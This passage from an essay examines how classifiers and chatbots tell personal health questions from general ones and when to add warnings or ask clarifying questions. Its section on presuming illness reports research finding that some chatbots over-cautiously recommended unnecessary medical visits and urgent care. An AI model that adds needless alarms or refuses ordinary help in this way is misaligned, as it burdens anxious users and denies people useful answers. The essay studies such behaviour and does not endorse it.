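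Tweets are also difficult to sort because people use the names of diseases figuratively. Karisani and Agichtein (2018), in *Did You Really Just Have a Heart Attack?*, collected 7,192 tweets that named one of six conditions. Annotators sorted them into reports of the writer's own illness, reports of someone else's, general awareness, and tweets that were not about health. About 19% were about a real person with the condition, and 70% of the "heart attack" tweets had nothing to do with health. Whether people wrote about themselves or someone else varied by condition. They described their own depression in 37% of depression tweets and someone else's in 3%, while for Alzheimer's disease the figures were 1% and 17%.

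A classifier that used single words and pairs of words reached a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.46. It was usually right when it identified a patient, but it missed more than half of them because its training examples contained only a few of the many ways to say that someone is ill. Karisani and Agichtein's own method used *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together, so it could recognise wording absent from its training examples. It also used the author's tweets from just before and after. Recall rose to 0.63 and precision fell to 0.80. Later researchers tried other clues. *Multi-task Learning for Personal Health Mention Detection on Social Media* (2022), for example, used emotion.

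Prompted language models now do much of this work. They recognise "the runs" as diarrhoea without anyone listing the phrase, and a researcher can change a category by rewriting its definition instead of labelling thousands of new examples. People still have to label a sample, but now mainly to check the model. Chat messages also contain more information than searches do. The health messages that Paruchuri and colleagues studied average 24 tokens, which are words or parts of words.

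Some search-log research now uses actual diagnoses instead of guessing who is ill. Barcroft, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *Using online search activity for earlier detection of gynaecological malignancy*, studied the searches of people whose family doctors had referred them to a London hospital with suspected cancer. The researchers could then compare those searches with the patients' eventual diagnoses.

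### Prompted language models

In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a keyword rule and then a language model to remove health professionals from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 synthetic health conversations for testing chatbots. The rule looked for tags and for phrases such as "I am a doctor", and found 799. They then gave the remaining English conversations to a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with written definitions and six examples, and allowed it to output only "True" or "False". It found another 828. If all of these labels are right, the rule caught just under half of the professionals. One of the researchers checked 412 of the conversations that the rule had not flagged, and the model was right on 95% of them.

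The prompt includes examples of both general and personal questions. One, on childhood vaccination times, is headed "General Health Question", and another, about a cousin whose fingertips have turned blue, is headed "Personal Health Concern". Both get the same label because the task was only to separate professionals from everyone else. DeLucia and colleagues' 95% figure therefore does not show how well the model can tell general questions from personal ones.

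Other classifiers could help with the student's case study. One in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) sorts conversations into work, coursework and personal use, which covers everything from recipes to relationships. It agreed with human labels on 88% of 194 conversations. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) describes a model that received a summary of the user's whole history before classifying a conversation. Its agreement with the human consensus had a kappa of 0.74. If the history were full of pharmacology essays, the question about the woman who has been vomiting for two days would be more likely to come from an exam paper. But a system that classified everything students wrote as coursework would miss the times when they were ill themselves.

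Among classifiers from 2025 and 2026, Microsoft's, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's, and the one behind HealthChat-11K come closest to separating general health questions from personal ones. None has a published sensitivity and specificity for that distinction.

### HealthChat-11K

Paruchuri and colleagues built HealthChat-11K, a collection of 11,000 real health conversations with 25,000 user messages, from two public datasets, WildChat-1M and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They first excluded conversations that were toxic or not in English. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, then filtered out those that were academic, fictional, sexually explicit or unrelated to health, which left about 37,000. A second prompt with more specific examples reduced these to about 16,000. The researchers removed several hundred more by hand and by searching for ones similar to unwanted examples, deleted 2,000 duplicates,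 and dropped any conversation in which more than half of the user's messages were out of scope.

Gemini also gave each remaining conversation one of 21 medical specialties and each message at least one of 32 codes, which the team had developed with two clinicians. Seven codes are for giving context, such as a main symptom, how long it has lasted or what medicines the person takes. Sixteen are for requests, six for managing the conversation (such as thanking the chatbot or disagreeing with it), and three for messages that are out of scope. The message about metformin and the runs could get four codes, for a current medicine, a main symptom, a duration and a question about side effects.

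Separate codes for context and requests help distinguish personal questions from general ones. A message with a context code is very likely a personal medical query, while one with only a request code could be general, ambiguous or personal. For example, the request code for side effects and interactions covers both "What are the side effects?" and a question about whether a drug interacts with the user's other medication.

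Requests were almost four times as common as any other kind of interaction, so people ask far more than they explain. Requests include personal questions such as "Is this an emergency?", so the ratio doesn't compare general questions with personal ones. After one request, the user's next message had a 57% chance of containing another. Mental health was an exception, because users often began by describing their main concern.

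About 23% of the messages asking for a treatment recommendation were leading questions, which suggested the answer the user hoped to hear, such as "Will this drug work for my condition?" Two clinicians reviewed 75 of them, and both judged the same 18 to be asking for something inappropriate, such as the dose of a herb that is not an accepted treatment. A classifier could correctly label all 18 as personal without detecting that they were inappropriate.

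The labels were fairly accurate. A human annotator found a precision of 0.84 for the codes at a middle level of detail, such as "treatment inquiry". In a test of 300 conversations, precision was 0.85 for choosing which ones to include. A separate expert checked ten examples of every code and found at least eight correct for each. But these checks covered only labels that the model assigned. Paruchuri and colleagues don't report recall, so readers can't tell from their figures how many symptoms or medicines the model missed.

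The filters also made the task easier by removing most exam cases and fictional patients, which are among the most likely causes of false alarms, before the coding was tested. The annotators' instructions also excluded anyone who was clearly a health professional. Academic questions are common in Copilot, so a live classifier would receive such messages all the time, and its precision could well be below 0.84. Even after the filtering, Paruchuri and colleagues found it hard to tell whether some questions about medical literature came from a well-read patient, a student or a researcher.

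### When a conversation turns personal

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what metformin does and then what its side effects are. In her third message she says she has been vomiting since Sunday, and in her fourth she asks whether people can take ibuprofen with metformin.

A classifier that labels each message by its wording alone would label the third message personal and the other three general. It would be wrong about the fourth, because ibuprofen can harm the kidneys of someone who is dehydrated, and she probably is. To label the fourth message correctly, the classifier also needs the third as input.

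A single label for the whole conversation can miss the vomiting. If the label is set by majority vote, three general messages outweigh one personal message. If it describes the main subject, like the single intent that Microsoft's classifier gives each conversation, it could easily be "information about a medicine". Neither label records that the conversation changed at the third message, and a chatbot would need that information to change its answers.

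*How People Use ChatGPT* shows how a single label fails when users do two things at once. Its second classifier labelled each message as asking, doing or expressing, and each conversation took the label of the majority of its messages. The classifier found 78% of the conversations that human annotators had labelled as expressing, but the annotators had given that label to only 35% of the conversations it put in the category. In the rest, people asked a question or wanted a task done but also disclosed enough about themselves to look expressive, as someone might when she describes her symptoms and asks about a drug.

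Another option is to call a conversation personal as soon as one message is. This rule catches the woman who is vomiting, but false alarms add up. If a classifier wrongly calls a general message personal 2% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation of *n* general messages is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

For ten messages, that is about 18%. The problem affects a minority of conversations, since 55% of those in HealthChat-11K had only one turn, which makes the two kinds of label the same. But 27% had three or more turns, so they were long enough to change the way hers did.

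Some researchers label both whole conversations and individual turns. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), for example, labels topics for each conversation and personal data for each turn. Accuracy averaged 76.8% across the study's tasks, and human annotators agreed with each other 83.8% of the time.

Giving the classifier a few earlier messages is a compromise. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) tested labels for single messages, which annotators read together with the three messages before them. The model matched the human majority on 77.9%, with a kappa of 0.57. Agreement among the humans was not much higher, at 0.61. Because mistakes about danger matter more, two researchers also read every message the model flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal ones but only 82 of the 133 violent ones. A window of three earlier messages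 can also be too short. If a user mentions kidney disease in her first message and asks about a dose in her sixth, the classifier labels her question without seeing the most important fact.

### Updating the label during a live chat

Researchers who label stored conversations can read them to the end, but a chatbot has to answer the first message before the user writes another. Accuracy figures for complete conversations therefore probably overstate how well a classifier would do in a live chat, where it has less text to work with, especially at the start. Karisani and Agichtein's method also benefits from later text, since it uses tweets that the same person posted afterwards.

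In some HealthChat-11K conversations, users left out a key fact until later. One user asked how to lower a lab test result and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and said nothing could be done about it. By then, a label or advice based on the first message would have been out of date.

A live system therefore needs to rerun the classifier at each message, on everything the user has said so far, and carry the result forward. Once the woman on metformin has mentioned vomiting, her question about ibuprofen is personal even though its wording is general.

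The label must also be able to change back. She might explain that the vomiting patient comes from her nursing course, or start asking about her son's asthma inhaler. In the second case the conversation is still personal but about a different patient, so the system has to track which facts belong to whom as well as whether the conversation is personal.

Developers can't stop users from mentioning their own health, even to a chatbot meant only for general information. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), a study of patient chatbots under EU medical device rules, lists how to handle these voluntary disclosures as one of seven design questions that developers have to settle.

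## What to do when the wording does not settle it

Some questions, such as "What are the side effects of metformin?", stay ambiguous no matter how good the classifier is, and the chatbot still has to answer them.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues could default to "general" because they were only counting stored conversations, and an analyst can correct a count once the classifier's error rates are known. Nobody can correct a chatbot's answer that way, because a sick person who got a list of common side effects and no warning would have closed the app long before anyone measured the error rate.

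A classifier that outputs the probability that a question is personal can help both to count personal questions and to decide how to answer them, without using the same label for both. Suppose it gives each of 100 questions about metformin a 10% chance of being personal. The best estimate is then that ten are personal, although choosing the likelier label for each question would give a count of zero. When deciding how to answer, the designer has to judge whether a 10% chance justifies a warning, based on how much harm an unnecessary warning or a missing one would do.

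### Four ways to answer

The chatbot can answer the metformin question as worded, listing nausea, diarrhoea and the other common side effects and adding that most ease after a couple of weeks. This answer suits the nursing student, but it could also reassure someone who is seriously ill.

The chatbot can treat an ambiguous question as personal and tell the user to take their tablets with food and see their pharmacist if the diarrhoea lasts. A student who asked the question then has to read advice about tablets she doesn't take. The advice may not suit a real patient either, since the chatbot doesn't know his dose, his symptoms or how well his kidneys work.

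The chatbot can also answer generally and say who should seek urgent help, for example "Anyone taking metformin who is vomiting and breathing fast should call 999." The sick man can recognise himself, and the student learns something that may come up in her exam, without the chatbot having to guess which of them is asking.

Or the chatbot can first ask, "Are you taking metformin yourself?" This is the only option that establishes whether he is, but the man gets no warning until he replies, and he may not reply. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that people valued such questions even when they delayed the answer by several turns. Everyone in those studies had come with a health question of their own, though, and a student might be less patient.

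### The threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the question is personal, *M* the cost of a missed personal query and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Correct decisions cost nothing. A general answer then has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and treating the question as personal has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Treating it as personal is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*

which rearranges to

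*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives this rule for any classifier that can make two kinds of mistake, and credits the explanation to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%.

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, treating a question as personal is slightly better even at a 5% chance that it is personal. Among 100 such questions, treating them all as general produces about five misses, which are as bad as 100 false alarms. Treating them all as personal produces about 95 false alarms.

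Doctors have a version of the same rule for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the threshold as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treatment to someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm to someone who doesn't. When *B* is 20 times *H*, the threshold is again 1/21.

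The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how bad someone considers one error relative to the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would agree to a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He must consider a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, designers whose chatbot treats a question as personal only when that is more likely than not have implicitly treated missing a patient as being as bad as irritating a student.

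The fraction *f* from the Copilot study, the share of "general" conversations that are really personal, is the average *p* for that category. If missing a personal question is 20 times as bad as treating a general one as personal, a chatbot that had to treat the whole category alike should stop treating it as general once *f* passed 5%, and the survey evidence makes it hard to believe that *f* is that low. But a chatbot can treat questions within the category differently. Few people who ask what the appendix does are worried about their own, and missing someone with only a mild worry would do little harm. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* allows for such differences in harm by setting a separate threshold for each case.

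The rule works only if the classifier's score is an accurate probability that a message is personal. A score may rank messages correctly and still be wrong as a probability, so *To do or not to do* (2021) specifies *calibrated* estimates, which here means that about 5% of the messages with a score of 5% turn out to be personal. Labellers can't check this from the text of an ambiguous question, so developers would have to ask a sample of users why they wanted to know.

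### What one extra sentence changes

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes how an email program called LookOut handled a similar problem. The program estimated the probability that a user reading a message wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar.

Asking people whether they want a meeting usually annoys those who don't less than opening a calendar over their email would, but is slightly worse for those who do than just opening it. This produces two thresholds for the probability that someone wants a meeting. Doing nothing is best below the lower threshold, asking is best between the two, and opening the calendar is best above the higher one. Horvitz also shows that anything that reduces the harm of an unwanted action lowers the threshold for taking it.

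A short conditional sentence does this for a health question, because a reader who doesn't need it loses only a few seconds. The table compares all four replies on the same basis. Its numbers are invented and show how bad each outcome is, measured in false alarms.

| Reply | Cost if the question is general | Cost if it is personal | Cheapest when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer generally | 0 | 20 | Below 0.7% |
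| Answer and add a condition | 0.1 | 5 | 0.7% to 12% |
| Ask first | 0.5 | 2 | 12% to 20% |
| Treat as personal | 1 | 0 | Above 20% |

The conditional sentence still leaves a loss of 5 when the question is personal, because some patients will skip it or have a problem that it doesn't mention. It therefore prevents only three quarters of the harm. But compared with a plain general answer, it adds just 0.1 to the loss on every general question and takes 15 off the loss on every personal one. That makes it worth adding when *p* is above 0.1 / 15.1, or about 0.7%, whereas the earlier threshold for doing something about a possible patient was 5%.

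Asking first adds another 0.4 for each general question and saves another 3 for each personal one, so it is worthwhile once the chance that a question is personal reaches 0.4 / 3.4, or about 12%. This threshold would be higher if many users left the chat when asked a question. It would be lower if it were hard to say in one sentence when the advice applies, for example because the right advice depends on several facts at once.

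The last row overstates the value of treating the question as personal. LookOut could open a calendar without knowing anything more about the user, but a chatbot that advises a patient without knowing about his kidneys may give him the wrong advice. If that missing information makes the result worse by more than 2 units per personal query, asking is better than assuming the question is personal at every value of *p*. For questions about medicines, then, the choice is mostly between adding a condition and asking. The chatbot can also do both by giving the general answer and the warning first, then asking its question, so that the answer isn't delayed.

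When LookOut could not determine which day a message referred to, it displayed the whole week and let the user pick, which was its equivalent of the conditional sentence. Horvitz's general advice to designers is that a system should do less, but do it correctly, when the user's aim is uncertain.

### Why the costs are disputed

Nobody has measured how much worse a missed personal query is than a false alarm. The estimate has to average over all misses, and most do no harm, because most people who feel sick on metformin get better. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one miss in 10,000 ends in a death and the rest do no harm. Someone who considers a death as bad as irritating 200,000 students with false alarms will judge the average miss to be as bad as 20 false alarms and set the threshold at about 5%. Someone who puts the number of students at two million will judge the average miss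 to be as bad as 200 false alarms and set the threshold at about 0.5%. More data could improve the estimate of how often a miss ends in death, but people would still have to judge how bad a death is compared with a false alarm.

Medicine has the same difficulty. Djulbegovic and colleagues write that the original model's treatment thresholds have typically looked implausibly different from the ones doctors use. One explanation they give is that the model left out the decision-maker's values. In their revised formula, the threshold doubles for a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much.

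Chatbot developers could publish results for a range of thresholds, as *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* does for software that decides which tissue samples need an expert's review. The paper concentrates on thresholds from 5%, at which a missed cancer counts about 19 times as much as an unnecessary review, to 30%, at which it counts 2.3 times as much. Developers could also let users set their own thresholds, as LookOut did for asking the user and for acting automatically. A nursing student could then turn the warnings down, although she would have to remember to turn them up again when she was ill.

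### Bromide instead of salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

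Once he improved, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online after consulting ChatGPT. He recovered during a three-week hospital stay.

The doctors never saw the patient's conversation with ChatGPT, so they don't know how he worded his question, whether he mentioned food, or whether the reply included a warning. Judging by the dates, they think he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. He had read there that bromide can replace chloride, which the doctors qualified with "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". So the case does not establish that a chatbot advised him to eat bromide.

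Their own test is more informative. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, and its reply included bromide. It said that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. The question could come from a chemist, someone cleaning a hot tub or someone planning meals, and a health classifier might well not flag it. Adding "Bromide is poisonous, so don't use it in food" would barely have inconvenienced the chemist.

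A warning might not have stopped this man, since he had studied nutrition at college and set out to experiment on himself. One patient and one test of an old model also can't show how often this happens.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, pointed to its terms of service when asked about the case, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. The terms state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. This disclaimer does not mention bromide. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that the company also said in 2025 that it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice. Someone who thinks he is asking about chemistry or cooking may see no reason to follow such a prompt, so a warning about bromide itself would still matter.

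### The normal range for a liver test

In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported on AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. Two of the searches were "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". The newspaper found that the summaries gave "masses of numbers, little context" and did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). Experts told the *Guardian* that someone with liver disease might see a "normal" number and put off follow-up care.

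Google removed the summaries for both searches. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that Google's own clinicians had checked the examples and often judged the summaries "not inaccurate", with reputable sites backing them up. The company added that when summaries lack some context, it works on broad improvements and acts under its policies where appropriate.

Google and its critics could both be right, because a normal range can be accurate as a general answer and still mislead a particular person. The search doesn't mention anyone, but many people who look up a normal range must have a test result to interpret, so *p* is probably far higher than for a question about how the liver works.

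A fifth option is not to answer, which here meant removing the summary. This prevents the misleading reply, but users still see excerpts from ordinary web pages, which may have the same fault. It also works only if the system recognises the question. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026) reports that slightly reworded searches could still bring up a summary, the same weakness a keyword rule has. Adding a condition to the answer would have been more useful to most readers: "Ranges vary between laboratories and patients, so compare your result with the range on your own report, and don't skip a follow-up because a number looks normal."

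### The case against presuming illness

Warnings can also do harm. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that over-cautious health answers are dangerous for people with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, who may seek reassurance repeatedly. Such answers can reinforce the anxiety that leads people to check their bodies constantly or have unnecessary tests. They also argue that some of this caution exists to protect companies from liability.

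Guo and colleagues tested three chatbots in August 2025 with 21 questions based on two of the researchers' experience of OCD. They judged that Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended an unnecessary medical visit in 52% of its answers, GPT-5 in 19% and Qwen in none. In one question, the user was not sure whether a passing dog had touched them. Gemini recommended treating any skin exposed to saliva and contacting medical authorities right away about rabies, though the user had not mentioned saliva. In a separate trial, Gemini and Qwen recommended urgent medical attention for a wound from a softball bat, apparently confusing it with the animal, which can carry rabies.

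These percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. The models are more than a year old, the sample is tiny, and agreement was only moderate (an average kappa of 0.53) when a second person rated ten of the answers. But the argument doesn't depend on the percentages, and it also applies to conditional sentences. Guo and colleagues criticise an answer that called the risk of catching a brain-infecting amoeba in the shower "extremely low" and then told the user to get immediate help if symptoms appeared. A warning to metformin users about lactic acidosis, which is also rare, has the same form. But metformin users face a known risk, with signs that call for urgent action, while a person who has had an ordinary shower faces almost none.

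Studies of web searching have had mixed results on how much health information alarms people. Martin, Quaye and colleagues (2019), in *A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching*, randomly assigned 300 emergency department patients with new, less urgent symptoms to search Google or not while they waited. Those who searched, typically for about four minutes, did not become more anxious. However, the researchers took the second anxiety reading after the patients had seen a clinician, who may have calmed them.

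In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* (Levine and Mehrotra, 2021), 5,000 American adults imagined that a close relative had the symptoms described in a written case. Their anxiety averaged 3.3 out of 5 both before and after they searched the internet, though people find an imagined illness less frightening than a real one.

People who describe their own searches report more distress. *eHealth literacy in emergency care* cites one study in which 39.9% of participants became anxious or worried while searching, and another in which about 70% often or always felt anxious afterwards. Searching also calms some people. *Web Use for Symptom Appraisal of Physical Health Conditions* summarises a survey of 515 Microsoft employees in which 38.5% said online health information had made them anxious at some point, and 50.3% said looking up symptoms had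 made them less anxious.

An average can stay the same even when some people get worse and others improve. Guo and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which people with high health anxiety felt worse after checking symptoms online, while those with low health anxiety felt relieved. Psychologists call repeated searching that increases distress *cyberchondria*. *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety* reports a strong correlation (0.63) between cyberchondria and health anxiety, but anxious people also search more, so the correlation doesn't show which causes which. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* concludes that there is no established direct evidence that chatbots cause cyberchondria.

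None of these studies measured the effect of one added warning, so the table's figure of 0.1 for its harm is a guess. If one curious reader in 20 has severe health anxiety and the warning does that reader 5 units of harm, the average harm rises to about 0.35, and the threshold for adding the warning rises from 0.7% to 2.2%. If two in five readers reacted that badly, the threshold would be 12%. Guo and colleagues estimate from earlier research that 30% to 50% of people who look up health questions online have health anxiety, though presumably far fewer would suffer that much from a single sentence.

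Careful wording can reduce the burden on the user. "Anyone taking metformin who..." lets her benefit from a warning without presuming that she is ill or requiring her to disclose anything. "How long have you had diabetes?" presumes that she is ill and asks for health information, which about a quarter of the people who use chatbots for health told Pew they were not comfortable sharing. A chatbot should also save warnings for dangers that are serious and that the reader can do something about, because at 0.1 units each, ten warnings burden a curious reader as much as being treated as a patient.

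When a user makes their anxiety plain, it is part of the patient context. In one of the test questions, a user said that doctors had evaluated their chest pain more than 20 times, found it benign and advised them against seeking more reassurance. Gemini's reply was a generic message to see a provider if worried. GPT-5's reply rated the risk of an emergency as low, advised against another trip to the emergency room and suggested ways to manage the anxiety. It still included a condition about new or severe symptoms.

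## Asking for the missing facts

A chatbot can learn about a patient by asking the user or by reading medical records or earlier chats. A man on metformin can report that he has been vomiting since Tuesday, which no record shows yet, but he may not know how well his kidneys work, which his last blood test would show. Answering questions takes him time and attention, but if the chatbot reads his records instead, he gives up some privacy and the records may be out of date.

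### Google's Wayfinding AI

Sayres and colleagues at Google built Wayfinding AI, a chatbot that asks users for context. They refined it over three rounds of interviews with 33 Americans, who each brought their own health question.

In the first round, ten people with unexplained symptoms tried two versions. One answered immediately and then asked questions, while the other asked at least four questions before it answered. Eight of the ten preferred the version that asked questions first. One person said it was more like talking to a doctor.

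In the second round, though, only one of ten participants directly answered the chatbot's questions. The chatbot's answers had become long, its questions came sometimes in the middle and sometimes at the end, and people missed them or thought they were rhetorical.

For the third round, the researchers moved the answer into its own column. The conversation and the chatbot's questions stayed on the left, and the best answer so far appeared on the right. Six participants preferred this layout, four preferred a single column and one had no preference. All eleven wanted the answer visible from the start, because some had not realised they could click to open it.

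The final study was a randomised, blinded comparison with 130 American adults, none of them health professionals. Each discussed a health question with both the two-column Wayfinding AI and an unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash, the Google model it was built on, in random order and for at least three minutes each. Most participants shared their conversations afterwards (119 with Wayfinding AI and 112 with Gemini):

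| | Wayfinding AI | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| First reply asked a specific clarifying question | 87.7% | 8.0% |
| First reply asked nothing | 4.2% | 90.1% |
| Average turns, questions about the cause of symptoms | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Average turns, other questions | 3.4 | 4.4 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance. When participants compared the two chatbots directly, they preferred Wayfinding AI for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, and how well it tailored its replies and understood their goals. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, help in reaching their goal, or which one they would choose next time.

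All of these results are about what users liked. Nobody checked whether the answers led to better decisions or better health, and the researchers had told participants not to act on them. A chatbot that asked sensible questions and then gave bad advice could have scored just as well. The layouts also differed, so some of the preference may have been for the second column.

### Choosing a question by elimination

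Language models are not very good at working out which facts they need. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 5,251 problems in logic, mathematics, biology, medicine and general knowledge. In the logic problems, the models almost never mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked exactly the right facts to ask for in more than 40% of problems with two missing facts, or 20% with three.

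The medical problems came from published diagnostic pathways, in which one finding determines what to ask next. For example, the next examination depends on whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic. Models that asked in the wrong order gave fewer correct answers, even when they got every fact they needed.

Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, leave the choice of question to a fixed program instead. Their Ambiguity Mitigation Agent works between the user and an ordinary chatbot. It relies on a *knowledge graph*, a database of linked concepts in which each diagnosis has links to its symptoms. When the task is to find a diagnosis, the agent works as follows:

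1. A language model picks out the symptoms in the user's message, and the program matches them to entries in the graph.
2. The program retrieves up to eight diagnoses with links to those symptoms and gives them equal weight.
3. It selects the symptom that would best divide the remaining diagnoses, and the language model words this as a yes-or-no question.
4. If the user answers "yes", the program removes every diagnosis that has no link to the symptom. If the user answers "no", it removes every diagnosis that does.
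5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until one diagnosis remains, no useful question is left, or it has asked five.
6. It passes the original message, the user's answers and the remaining diagnoses to the chatbot, which writes the reply.

The program measures how well a question divides the diagnoses by how much it should reduce uncertainty, in bits. If *n* diagnoses remain and *m* of them have links to the symptom, the expected reduction is

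log₂ *n* − (*m*/*n*) log₂ *m* − ((*n* − *m*)/*n*) log₂ (*n* − *m*)

With eight equally likely diagnoses, asking about a symptom that fits four of them gives 3 − 2 = 1 bit of information. Asking about a symptom that fits only one gives 0.54 bits on average, because the answer will probably be "no" and leave seven. Three questions that each halve the list narrow eight diagnoses to one.

Because the weights start out equal, the rule doesn't account for how common or dangerous each diagnosis is. A telephone nurse asks about the most dangerous possibility first, even if the answer is likely to rule out only that one. A single truthful answer can also eliminate the correct diagnosis. Someone having a heart attack without chest pain would answer "no" when asked about chest pain, and the program would remove heart attack from the list.

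### What the agent's scores mean

Abbasian and colleagues tested the agent with five language models. The first benchmark had 1,034 cases from computer-generated patient records, with an average of eight symptoms each. The researchers hid about half of the symptoms, and a program with the full list answered the agent's questions. With the agent's help, the models put the exact diagnosis first in 57.7% to 71.1% of cases. Without it, they did so in at most 11.0%, whether they answered directly or rephrased the question first.

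The scoring probably explains part of that gap, because it required the exact name of the diagnosis. A program that always answered "viral sinusitis" would have scored 29%, far more than any of the unassisted models. Those models may often have named the right illness differently, while the agent supplied names from its graph. When the researchers counted any diagnosis in the right broad category as correct, the average was 89.5% with the agent and 79.1% for direct answers. When they required a match within the narrower groups of a standard disease classification, the averages were 79.5% and 35.4%.

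The questions therefore helped most in telling similar illnesses apart. But three respiratory infections made up 68% of the cases, and someone deciding whether to see a doctor about a sore throat may not need to know which infection they have.

The researchers also built the benchmark so that asking questions would help. They kept only cases in which the visible symptoms fitted several diagnoses and the agent could learn the rest only by asking. The high scores show that the agent can find a deciding fact when there is one, but not how often real messages lack such a fact. The test also had no cases in which asking was unnecessary, so it can't show whether the agent would answer a nursing student without asking questions first. Its simulated patients answered every question correctly with a plain yes or no, whereas real patients forget things, guess and misunderstand.

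The second benchmark had 487 questions about whether a food was safe for someone with a particular health condition, such as diabetes, a food allergy or pregnancy. The agent had to discover the condition by asking, but the models without the agent received it in the question. The test therefore compares a model that has the condition and evidence from the graph with a model that has only the condition, and doesn't measure the benefit of asking.

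| Model | Accuracy with agent | Accuracy, direct answer | Unsafe foods missed with agent (of 186) | Unsafe foods missed, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 88.3% | 14 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 81.3% | 6 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 89.5% | 26 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.9% | 83.8% | 8 | 8 |
| Mistral Large | 86.4% | 85.0% | 9 | 9 |

Accuracy rose for all five models with the agent. Gemini wrongly restricted about 21 safe foods instead of 46, but it missed five times as many unsafe ones. It therefore did better without the agent if missing an unsafe food is more than about 1.2 times as bad as forbidding a safe one. For someone with a serious allergy, missing an unsafe food is surely much worse than that.

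The agent asked an average of six questions about each food, and as many as eleven. Few people would answer eleven questions to find out whether they can eat a banana, though the study did not test how many questions people would answer.

### Asking, assuming and failing to notice

Most chatbots have no separate program to choose their questions, so the language model has to detect that a fact is missing and then ask for it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised more than half of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked to answer, even the models that asked most often included a clarifying question in only about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie attribute this to training that rewards answers people rate as useful,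 which does little to encourage models to say that a question is unclear.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied *deep research agents*, which search the web in many steps and write long reports with citations. In October 2026 they reported what happened when they removed details from research questions. They counted how often each agent asked the user for clarification, stated an assumption and carried on, or gave no sign of noticing. The ranges below cover three sets of questions from which they had removed every kind of detail they studied, including the population, the place and the technical terms:

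| Agent | Asked | Assumed | Did not notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

When the researchers removed only the scope of a question, such as its time period or population, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification less than 2% of the time.

Some of the questions were medical, but none came from patients asking about their own health, so the percentages may not apply to health chatbots. One example still shows what could go wrong for a patient. The full question was about tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, inhaled as a mist after a tonsil operation. When the researchers removed the mention of the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood, and its score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across the study, missing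 details did not significantly reduce how well the citations supported the text, so a patient could check every source without discovering that the answer didn't fit their case.

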